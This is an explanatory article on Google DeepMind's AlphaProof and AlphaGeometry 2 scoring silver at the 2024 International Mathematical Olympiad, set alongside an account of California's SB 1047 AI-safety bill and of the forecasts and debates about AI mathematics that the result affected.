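# AlphaProof's Olympiad silver and Anthropic's SB 1047 amendments: AI in the week of 25 July 2024

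## The contest, the bill and the newsletter

On 25 July 2024 Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together reached a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). The same day, Axios' *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024) made public that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had taken a position on SB 1047, a bill before the California legislature on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Anthropic (2024) had written to the legislature two days earlier, offering its support only if legislators made substantial changes to the bill.

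The two events were largely unrelated, but the same issue of a newsletter covered both. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Every week he gathers AI news, papers and disputes, quotes from them at length and adds his own verdicts. He takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously and favoured SB 1047. Issue 75, "Math is Easier", appeared on 1 August 2024, and a narrated version runs for two hours and 23 minutes. Mowshowitz opened the issue by arguing against people who thought AI progress was stalling. In the Olympiad section, also headed "Math is Easier", he noted that DeepMind's news had come two hours after he published a post mentioning how hard IMO problems were to solve. He gave SB 1047 four sections, more than he had wanted to. Other topics included Meta's new Llama model and a newspaper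 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

### The Olympiad

The IMO has run since 1959. Contestants are school students, some of whom train for thousands of hours. They have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems in algebra, combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory. The problems require little theory beyond advanced school mathematics, but they are hard because no standard method solves them. A contestant has to find an idea and then write a complete proof. Many winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, competed in the IMO as students. Machine learning researchers came to treat the contest as a test of mathematical reasoning.

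Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and graders can give partial credit for real progress. The medal thresholds vary from year to year with the difficulty of the paper and the strength of the field. In 2024, gold required 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants earned it. Four perfect solutions are worth 28 points, so a contestant who solved four problems also needed at least one point from another problem to win gold.

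### Proofs in Lean

A proof on paper is an argument addressed to a trained reader, and it leaves out whatever the writer expects that reader to fill in. Lean is a programming language and proof checker that allows no such gaps. The mathematician writes both the statement and its proof as code, and the computer verifies every step. Here is a complete Lean proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

```
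theorem and_swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first bracket introduces two arbitrary propositions, P and Q. The second assumes "P and Q" and names its proof `h`. The claim, "Q and P", follows the next colon. Everything after `:=` is the proof, which takes the second half of `h`, a proof of Q, and the first half, a proof of P, and combines them in that order. If the halves are left in their original order, Lean rejects the line because it has a proof of P where it needs a proof of Q. The proof of an Olympiad problem is far longer, but Lean checks every step in the same way.

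This matters for machine learning because a language model trained on ordinary mathematical prose can produce an argument that reads well but contains a false step, which takes a competent human time to find. Lean checks proofs automatically, and fluent wording has no effect on the result. A system can therefore attempt a problem thousands of times, keep only the attempts that pass, and learn from those without anyone marking its work. Chess gives a learning program a similar advantage because the rules determine who won.

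Working in Lean has drawbacks. As Google DeepMind pointed out, people have written far less formal mathematics than ordinary mathematics, so a model has few human examples to learn from. Lean also guarantees only that the proof is correct for the statement entered. If the formalization (the translation of the problem into Lean) is wrong, a correct proof answers the wrong question. And because a formal proof either passes or fails, a system that submits only finished proofs will in practice score in steps of seven at the IMO, so it can get 28 or 35 but is unlikely to get 29.

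### SB 1047 up to July 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. In California, this means that they backed the bill and campaigned for it from outside the legislature.

The bill's first versions worked differently from the one that Anthropic read. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for legislators, described a scheme built on a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities. If it could not, it had to adopt a list of safeguards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody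 can test a model that does not exist yet, and called this a catch-22. The objection was a good one, and an Assembly committee largely accepted it. According to the committee analyses reprinted in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), amendments in June removed the exemption for models that developers had declared safe in advance and gave every developer of a large enough model the same duties.

The Senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's record of its progress, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Two Assembly committees then approved it, by 8 to 0 on 18 June and by 9 to 1 on 2 July. The text amended on 3 July was the current version in the week of Anthropic's letter.

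**Which models.** In that text, LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning took on the duties for it. The analysis for the June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models of the day used roughly a tenth of the required computing power, which would mean the bill applied to no existing model. From 2027 the state could change the computing threshold by regulation, but only the legislature could change the $100 million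 threshold, apart from yearly adjustments for inflation.

SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes and left everyday harms such as bias or fraud to other laws. It defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage also counted if they resulted from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity counted too. Harm from information that people could find without a covered model did not count.

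**The safety and security protocol.** Before it began training, a developer had to put in place a written plan for preventing such harms. Following the plan had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined the phrase only as less than full or practical certainty. It is somewhat stricter than reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard under which people in California are already liable for injuries they cause through carelessness. The plan had to specify the tests and what results would be sufficient, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. It also had to state when the developer would shut the model down.

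Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and put safeguards in place, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. Once a year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model). From 2028 an independent auditor would check compliance every year.

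A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, was to receive all these documents. It would be part of California's Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board with seats for the open-source community, industry and academia. The division would review the certifications, publish anonymised incident reports, advise the Attorney General on possible violations and, from 2027, set the computing threshold. It would also issue guidance on safety practice. Developers would have to "consider" that guidance but not necessarily follow it, though a developer that departed from it might have found this hard to explain in court. The division would also draft model jury instructions, including how to judge whether one company's protocol was worse than those of similar companies.

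**Enforcement before harm.** Under the July text, breaking any of these duties was unlawful in itself, and the Attorney General could sue whether or not anyone had been harmed. From 2026, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the cost threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. A court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Enforcement before harm therefore meant mainly fines for an inadequate plan or a missed duty, and that summer's argument over the bill was largely about those fines.

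**Whistleblowers, cloud customers and prices.** The bill also had three sets of rules that were largely separate from the protocol. Developers could not stop employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules. The protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and it applied to warnings about a dangerous model even if nobody had broken a law. In June, current and former employees of AI companies had published an open letter asking for a "right to warn", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with a passage from it.

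When a customer rented enough capacity to train a covered model, companies running very large computing clusters had to record who the customer was, how they paid and what they wanted the computers for. They also had to be able to switch the job off. The rule applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, fast enough for a training run to pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

The pricing rule was meant to promote competition. It required cluster operators and developers selling access to covered models to publish uniform prices and not discriminate unlawfully among buyers. Economic Security California Action argued, in a statement that CalMatters reproduces, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models and could favour some customers over others. That may well have been a real problem, but it has no obvious connection with catastrophic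 risk. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which even one of the bill's opponents praised.

Besides the three sponsors, the bill's supporters included the Future of Life Institute, research groups such as Redwood Research, and some small AI companies. Trade associations opposed it, including TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce. CalChamber (2024) called the requirements "confusing and infeasible" and said AI safety was a matter for the federal government, while the Chamber of Progress feared that the bill would entrench the largest companies.

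### The last committee

After the vote of 2 July, SB 1047 had one committee left to clear, Assembly Appropriations, which examines what bills will cost the state. Appropriations committees move costly bills to a "suspense file" and then decide them all in a single hearing, with no further testimony. A bill can pass, pass with amendments or stay on the file, and a bill that stays there normally goes no further that year. A proposal for a state Office of Artificial Intelligence had ended that way in the Senate's appropriations committee. SB 1047 went onto the Assembly's file on 7 August, and the hearing followed on 15 August. The chair, Buffy Wicks, announced at the start that there were 315 bills, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024).

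After that hearing, the bill needed only a vote of the full Assembly and the Senate's consent to the Assembly's changes, and the session closed at the end of August. Members could still amend it on the floor, but two weeks was little time to rewrite a bill of this length. Anyone who wanted a different SB 1047 had to persuade Wicks's committee, and Anthropic addressed its letter to Wicks. Mowshowitz also told his readers that the final opportunity for revisions was close, and that he expected to save his closing arguments for the text that resulted.

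## How AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems

Google DeepMind gave only an outline of its method in July 2024. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the details in *Nature* in November 2025, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Their figures describe the published version of AlphaProof. They had trained the July 2024 version, which attempted the contest problems, in a similar way.

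### A game against Lean

People usually write Lean proofs interactively, using commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean displays the available facts and the remaining goals. In the "P and Q" example, the tactic `constructor` would split the goal "Q and P" into two goals, Q and P. The proof is complete when no goals are left. Hubert and colleagues treated this as a single-player game in which Lean's display is the board position and each tactic is a move. They then adapted AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that had mastered chess and Go by playing against itself.

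The player consists of a neural network and a search. The network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It reads Lean's display, suggests a few tactics to try, and estimates how many steps the proof still needs.

The team first trained the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text. They then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics. Fine-tuning took only about 10 TPU-days, the equivalent of 10 days of computation on one of Google's AI chips. The network could now imitate human proofs, but the team wanted it to learn from its own.

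AlphaProof needed many formalized problems to train on, because each theorem is a new starting position, unlike in chess, where every game starts from the same one. People had formalized far too few, so the team built a translator to turn problems into Lean statements. Experts formalized about 2,500 problems by hand, and the team fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on the results. When a problem had an expert version, AlphaProof helped check the machine's translation. If it could prove the two statements equivalent, the team added the translation to the training data. The finished translator turned about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. This took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the reinforcement learning that followed.

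Many of the translations were wrong. Given one attempt at each of 50 representative IMO problems, the translator was correct 60 percent of the time, and only a third of the time in combinatorics. These errors mattered surprisingly little for training, because AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated problem. Suppose the original problem is to prove that every prime greater than 2 is odd, and the translator drops the condition "greater than 2". The resulting statement is false, and AlphaProof can disprove it with the counterexample 2. Lean checks that disproof as strictly as it would check a proof of the original, so the network learns something true either way. A bad translation does harm only when someone needs the answer to the original problem, as at the Olympiad.

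The main training loop ran for about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips working for 20 days. A scheduler selected a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. The scheduler prioritised new statements and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed more search after each failure. Successful proofs and disproofs became training data, and the team discarded the failures. One tenth of each training batch still came from Mathlib.

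### How the search keeps score

The network's suggestions are often wrong, so AlphaProof explores many lines of proof as a branching tree. From each position it follows the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c · p · √N / (n + 1)

where n is the number of times it has already followed that tactic and N is the total for all tactics from that position. The factor p comes from the probability that the network gave the tactic, and c is a weight that grows slowly. Q is higher the shorter the proof is likely to be. With the settings that Hubert and colleagues list in their supplement, Q is 0.99 to the power k − 1, where k is the estimated number of steps left. A tactic that should finish the goal at once scores 1, and one that should lead to a six-step proof scores about 0.95. The other term shrinks each time the search follows a tactic, which sends it back to tactics it has neglected.

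AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so the shortest proof has the highest total. When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. Suppose that one splitting step leaves two subgoals, which need 3 and 5 further steps. The total is −1 − 5 = −6, whereas adding up every step would give −1 − 3 − 5 = −9. If the subgoals needed 4 steps each, the plain sum would still be −9, but AlphaProof's total would be −5. The rule therefore rewards dividing a problem evenly. The search also tends to work on the hardest unproved subgoal first, which makes sense because proving the others is useless if that one fails.

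AlphaProof keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier position, because it has no opponent and doesn't have to commit to a move as a chess program does.

### Training on a single problem

When even a very long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, in which it keeps training while it works on that problem. Gemini, prompted with examples from a collection of 791 pairs of problems and variants, writes new versions of the target problem in Lean. Some are simpler or more general, and others are possible intermediate steps. A program adds more variants by systematically changing the assumptions or the conclusion. Promising variants serve as examples for the next batch, and the process repeats for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands of variants.

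A copy of the network then repeats the earlier training loop on only these variants and the target. Solving the easy variants updates the network's weights so that it can solve harder ones and, with luck, eventually the target. Hubert and colleagues cite the mathematician George Pólya, who advised stuck students to find a related problem and solve that first. AlphaProof follows this advice on a scale no student could, and ends up with a network specialised for one problem.

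### The contest, problem by problem

The team stopped the main training and froze the system's settings before the IMO released its problems. Two independent judges had agreed to mark the solutions by the official rules: Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist and former IMO gold medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems.

Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges had accepted this beforehand because they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal statements. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated P1, P2 and P6, the three problems AlphaProof went on to solve. The human translation therefore probably didn't raise the system's score, though experts would still have been needed to confirm that the automatic translations were correct.

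Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, and the experts left the answer blank. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, generated 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. The correct answer was among the candidates every time. *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024) is a discussion that a member of the AlphaProof team opened on the Lean community's chat server. In it, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician prominent in that community, wrote on the day of the announcement that he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds" if the experts had supplied the answers.

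**P1 (algebra)** asked for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. Wrong answers are easy to refute. For example, "all integers" fails at α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3 is odd. AlphaProof eliminated 99 percent of the wrong candidates in its ten-minute searches. The full proofs of P1, P2 and P6 each took two to three days of test-time training.

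**P2 (number theory)** was to find all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a settles on a constant value g as n grows. The only such pair is a = b = 1. AlphaProof refuted 98 percent of the wrong candidates. The key is to look at remainders after division by ab + 1. By Euler's theorem, some large n makes aⁿ behave like 1/a, which is the same as −b because ab leaves remainder −1. Then ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b and, by the same argument, bⁿ + a, so it divides g. Another large n makes aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1, so ab + 1 divides both b + 1 and a + 1, which is possible only if a and b are both 1.

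AlphaProof found this idea, but its proof is strange. Floris van Doorn, another participant in the chat, noticed that it opens with an induction on the number 12, with all the substance of the argument in the base case and a trivial induction step. Kim Morrison took the odd style as a sign that AlphaProof had learned mostly by playing against Lean and much less by reading human proofs. That fits the training described above. Lean accepts any valid step, even a pointless one, and the small penalty for length evidently did not remove all the pointless ones.

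**P6 (algebra)** was the hardest problem of the contest, and only five contestants solved it. It defines a class of functions f on the rational numbers by requiring that, for every x and y, at least one of two equations holds. Contestants had to find the largest possible number of different values of f(r) + f(−r), which is 2. The quick refutations removed only 7 percent of the wrong candidates, because refuting any answer above 2 requires proving a smaller upper bound, which is already much of the problem.

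*AlphaProof and the IMO*, an essay on the blog Lemmata, compares AlphaProof's solution of P6 with the human ones. People generally begin by proving general facts about f, such as that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof instead worked through a very long list of cases, and the essay calls the result "a complete grind". It concludes that AlphaProof solved the problems that reward persistence and missed those that demand deeper understanding. This is fair about P6, because much of its difficulty for contestants came from having to accumulate many intermediate results in limited time, which hardly affected a system that had days. AlphaProof's proof is nonetheless correct, and no earlier system could have produced it.

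**P3 and P5 (combinatorics)** remained unsolved. P3 was about an infinite sequence in which, from some point on, each term counts how often the previous term has already appeared. In P5, a snail called Turbo has to cross a grid with hidden monsters, and contestants had to find the number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. P5 takes almost no mathematical knowledge to understand, yet the experts failed to express it in Lean on the first day. To formalize "guarantees", they had to define a strategy as a function from everything the snail has learned so far to its next attempt, and then quantify over all such functions. Gemini gave the right answer, three attempts, but AlphaProof couldn't prove it.

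### AlphaGeometry 2 and point E

P4 was the geometry problem. Mathlib lacked so much school geometry that many Olympiad problems could hardly be stated in it, so the team used a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, with its own formal language. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a conventional program that applies fixed rules of geometry. The engine starts from the given facts and derives new ones about equal angles, ratios, circles and similar triangles until it can find no more. Often the proof also needs a point that is not in the original figure. The language model, which the team trained on about 300 million computer-generated theorems, proposes such points, and the engine runs again after each proposal. Several searches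 run in parallel and share the facts they prove.

The new engine was more than 300 times faster than the first AlphaGeometry's, and the new formal language covered 88 percent of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66 percent. At the announcement, Google DeepMind said AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83 percent of the problems from the past 25 years, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor. Chervonyi and colleagues later reported that AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems (84 percent) and its predecessor 27 (54 percent), and estimated that an average gold medallist would solve about 41.

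P4 is to prove that, in a triangle ABC whose inscribed circle has centre I, the angles KIL and XPY add up to 180 degrees. K and L are the midpoints of two sides, X and Y are the points where certain tangents to the inscribed circle meet the third side, and P lies on the circle through A, B and C. The problem could not have been stated in the language of the first AlphaGeometry, which had no way to express a sum of angles. AlphaGeometry 2 solved it 19 seconds after receiving the formalization.

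AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, E, on line BI, chosen so that angle AEB is a right angle. This makes triangle ABE similar to triangle YBI, since both have a right angle and half of the original triangle's angle at B. It also makes the midpoint L useful, because the midpoint of a right triangle's longest side is equally far from all three corners. From the resulting ratios, the engine showed that line AI divides angle KIL into two parts equal to the angles of triangle PXY at Y and X. The remaining angle of that triangle is XPY, so angles KIL and XPY add up to 180 degrees. Human contestants would more typically use trigonometry or complex numbers.

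Later work suggests that the language model matters less in such solutions than the inspired look of point E implies, and that fast deduction accounts for much of the success. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a system that solved 25 of 30 IMO problems by adding points at random, as many as the first AlphaGeometry had solved. With simple rules for choosing the points, it solved 28, and it solved the 2024 problem in less than 20 seconds. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports solving 44 of the 50 problems with a tiny fraction of AlphaGeometry 2's training data.

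### Gowers's verdict and the cost of harder problems

In the announcement, Gowers called it very impressive that the program could find a non-obvious construction, and "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". He also posted reservations on X, noting that people had translated the problems into Lean and that some of the solutions had taken more than 60 hours. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024) quotes his view that human contestants with that much time "would undoubtedly have scored higher". He expected the times to come down, but wanted to know how the time required would grow as the problems got harder.

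Hubert and colleagues later gave a partial answer by running AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems with four different amounts of computation per problem. AlphaProof used only search at the two smaller amounts and test-time reinforcement learning at the two larger ones.

| Computation per problem | All | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
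| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

From the first row to the second, computation grows 360-fold and the overall rate rises by 10.5 points. The next hundredfold increase adds 10.2 points, and the last tenfold increase adds 4.4. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore brings four to five more solved problems in every hundred, with no sign of a ceiling up to 500 TPU-days. At the same pace, a rate of 75 percent would require thousands of times more computation than the last row.

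That calculation holds the trained network fixed, but better training reduces the amount of search needed. By the end of its main training, AlphaProof could solve about 30 percent of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of search, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more. So Gowers was probably right that the times would fall. Still, the table suggests that the computation a given system needs rises steeply as problems get harder.

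Combinatorics is the exception to the steady gains. Even with 500 TPU-days, AlphaProof's success rate in combinatorics was less than half its rate in algebra with two minutes. More computation alone was not going to fix this. Part of the reason may be that the translator did poorly in combinatorics, which left AlphaProof with fewer faithfully translated problems to practise on. P5 also showed how badly some combinatorics problems fit into Lean.

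### What "silver" meant

Gowers and Myers gave full marks to all four solutions, for a total of 28 points. That was one point short of gold and the highest score in the silver range, which began at 22. The problems were new and the system's settings were frozen, so memorised solutions cannot explain the result.

The systems matched silver medallists in score but worked under very different conditions. Contestants read the problems in ordinary language and had nine hours for all six, while AlphaProof received expert translations and spent two to three days on each problem it solved. Buzzard asked on the day whether one can claim a silver medal under those conditions, and pointed out that the students would have solved far more in three days.

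The score also depended on the mix of subjects. At the highest rates in the table, and with AlphaGeometry 2's 84 percent for geometry, an exam with two algebra problems, two combinatorics problems, one number theory problem and one geometry problem would yield an average of about 24 points. That would also earn silver, so the actual 28 points were above average, but the silver was not a fluke. If a third combinatorics problem replaced one of the algebra problems, the average would drop to about 20, which would have earned bronze in 2024.

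## What the result did to forecasts

Before July 2024, most people who publicly forecast AI's performance at the IMO had tried to predict when a machine would win gold, so it mattered to them that AlphaProof's score was one point short of it.

The best-known forecast was a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the dangers of AI. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky expected abrupt jumps. They looked for an event they disagreed about, and Christiano recorded the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The event was an AI winning gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Christiano gave it less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky more than 16 percent. The AI had to be built before the contest and meet the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal for a machine contestant. If an AI won gold on those terms, Yudkowsky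 would earn one "bit" of credibility, because he had given the event twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, since 92 percent is not much more than 84 percent.

Christiano also wrote that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in AI's abilities, from 30 to perhaps 50 percent. A silver would not change either probability.

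He gave a 4 percent chance to a harder feat, solving the single hardest problem, and set a rule for choosing that problem. It was normally P6, but it was P3 if P6 was geometry, or if P3 was combinatorics and P6 was algebra. The 2024 paper met that last condition, so P3 counted as the hardest. AlphaProof solved P6 but not P3.

Other forecasters were no bolder. In 2022 a tournament asked 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, among other questions, when an AI would win IMO gold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters put the chance of the gold that came in July 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts put it at 8.6 percent.

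Forecasts on prediction websites leaned the other way. Metaculus, which pools its members' forecasts, had asked since March 2021 when an open-source AI would win gold on the most recent IMO paper. After the silver, the median forecast on *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026, with half the probability between March 2025 and October 2028. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* tracked the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet and would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged a gold. An early trader pushed its price down from 58 to 40 percent and complained that the bet would lock up his money for years. Prices are a weak guide to probability in markets that take years to resolve, but even 40 percent was far above both men's forecasts.

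The Manifold price jumped about 20 points on a leaked report of the silver, which the publisher retracted, and about 30 points when DeepMind announced the result. Soon afterwards it stood at 69 percent.

Yet the silver settled none of these questions, because it was not a gold and AlphaProof had taken days over problems for which the bet allowed hours. Christiano later specified on the Manifold page that the system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours and that partial credit didn't count. People could translate the problems into a formal language but could not supply the answers, and AlphaProof had met that last condition. Traders were betting on the 2025 contest, the last one that counted, and by the first half of 2025 the price had fallen back to 45 percent.

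### One problem type at a time

Mowshowitz saw the silver as one step in a sequence. AlphaGeometry had dealt with geometry, AlphaProof had added algebra and number theory, and combinatorics was now the "missing ingredient". He wrote that in most years DeepMind would probably have faced a different mix of problems and won gold. Once it added a combinatorics system, which he jokingly called its "AlphaCombo branch", it would nearly exhaust the IMO as a test.

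He expected people to object that IMO problems come from a "remarkably fixed distribution", so solving them is far from doing real mathematics, and he partly accepted this. But he thought that people who dismissed each new ability as AI's last would keep being wrong. He thought it better to predict that AI was "damn likely to reach the next level, then the one after that".

Readers had already argued about the distribution of Olympiad problems under *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a post about a 2023 even-odds bet that Mowshowitz had agreed to adjudicate. One commenter guessed that anyone who had read every published Olympiad problem would find at least a couple of familiar ones on a new paper. Others answered that serious contestants also practise on old problems, so a machine doing the same has no unfair advantage. A former member of South Korea's team raised a more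 serious difference between Olympiad and research problems. Contestants know that each problem has a solution short enough to find within the time limit, and researchers have no such assurance.

Christiano took a middle position in the same discussion. The hardest research problems take people 100 to 1,000 times longer than an IMO problem, but he thought the IMO was "just not very far away" from the work of productive scientists. He would have been surprised if 1,000 to 10,000 times more computation and suitable training data could not close the gap. This disagreement is harder to settle than the one about gold because it is about how well an ability transfers to problems unlike those in training.

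The claim about "most years" is easier to test. Take AlphaGeometry 2's 83 percent for geometry and the rates that AlphaProof later reached with its largest computing budget: 72.6 percent in algebra, 75.7 in number theory and 20.3 in combinatorics. Treat the problems as independent. The 2024 paper had two algebra problems, two combinatorics problems, one in number theory and one in geometry. The chance of solving all four problems outside combinatorics is

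0.726² × 0.757 × 0.83 ≈ 0.331

and the chance of solving at least one of the two combinatorics problems is 1 − 0.797² ≈ 0.365. Multiplying the two gives 12.1 percent. Another 1.7 percent comes from solving both combinatorics problems and missing one of the others, so the chance of five or more solutions is about 14 percent.

Replacing one combinatorics problem with a second geometry problem raises that to about 36 percent:

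| Problems solved | 2024 mix | Two geometry, two algebra, one number theory, one combinatorics |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| Exactly five | 12.5% | 30.2% |
| Exactly four | 35.6% | 37.4% |

*What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI published shortly before the 2025 contest, found that four solutions had been enough for gold in three of the previous ten years. If that holds for three contests in ten, the chance of gold is about 25 percent with the 2024 mix and 47 percent with the more favourable one. "Most years" was therefore too strong, though not absurdly so. Christiano, reasoning from the kinds of problem AlphaProof could solve, thought such a performance would win gold in 10 to 20 percent of years.

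The estimate is rough because the rates are averages over old problems of every difficulty. A paper on which four solutions are enough for gold is usually hard, which would probably lower the machine's score too. Mowshowitz was right that the 2024 mix was unlucky. By Epoch AI's count, only three of the previous ten contests had two combinatorics problems as hard as those in 2024.

### Was progress stalling?

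In the same issue, Mowshowitz answered sceptics including Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. Knoop had said that progress towards human-level AI had "stalled", because models in 2024 had mostly become faster and cheaper. Mowshowitz replied that they had also become substantially better, that several companies had overtaken the previous best model, and that earlier leaps between generations had taken years.

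Some of his readers were not persuaded. One had used GPT-4 for about 18 months and saw no improvement, and found the newer GPT-4o clearly worse for complex programming. Another replied that it was too early to call a stall, because the best new models were somewhat better than the original GPT-4 after at most a tenfold increase in training computation, and companies had not yet built the much larger computing clusters they were planning. The second argument was better, since a programmer's disappointment with a few products was real evidence about those products but weak evidence about models that nobody had trained yet.

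The next big advance came in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which spends more time on harder problems. A trader on the Manifold market suggested that contest mathematics might not need a specialised system.

The issue also reported that the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a model called GPT-5 being released in 2024 at 60 percent. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Under the usual scoring rule, which squares the error, the forecast scores 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. Mowshowitz quoted the odds without relying on them. He wrote that progress was happening whether or not a GPT-5-level model arrived on schedule, and the missed date did not mean that progress had stalled.

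### Gold in 2025

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's IMO problems. Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* as saying that the model worked from the official problem statements in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Two days later Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's gold in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed that Google's model had also scored 35 (Dawn, 2025) and said that graders had found most of its solutions easy to follow.

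Both companies won with general-purpose reasoning models, not by adding an AlphaCombo. Wei said that OpenAI had not relied on any "narrow, task-specific methodology". Google's model did have some special preparation. Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes DeepMind's list, which includes extra training on theorem-proving data, a set of good solutions to earlier problems, and some general hints. The specialist approach also still worked. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that a system from the company Harmonic solved the same five problems by writing formal proofs, as AlphaProof does.

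None of these systems solved P6, a combinatorics problem. Mowshowitz had identified this weakness correctly, but a machine could win gold without overcoming it. A former IMO silver medallist had raised this possibility in a comment under Christiano's 2022 post, pointing out that a machine could have scored 35 points at the 2015 IMO without making any progress on the final problem, which was combinatorics.

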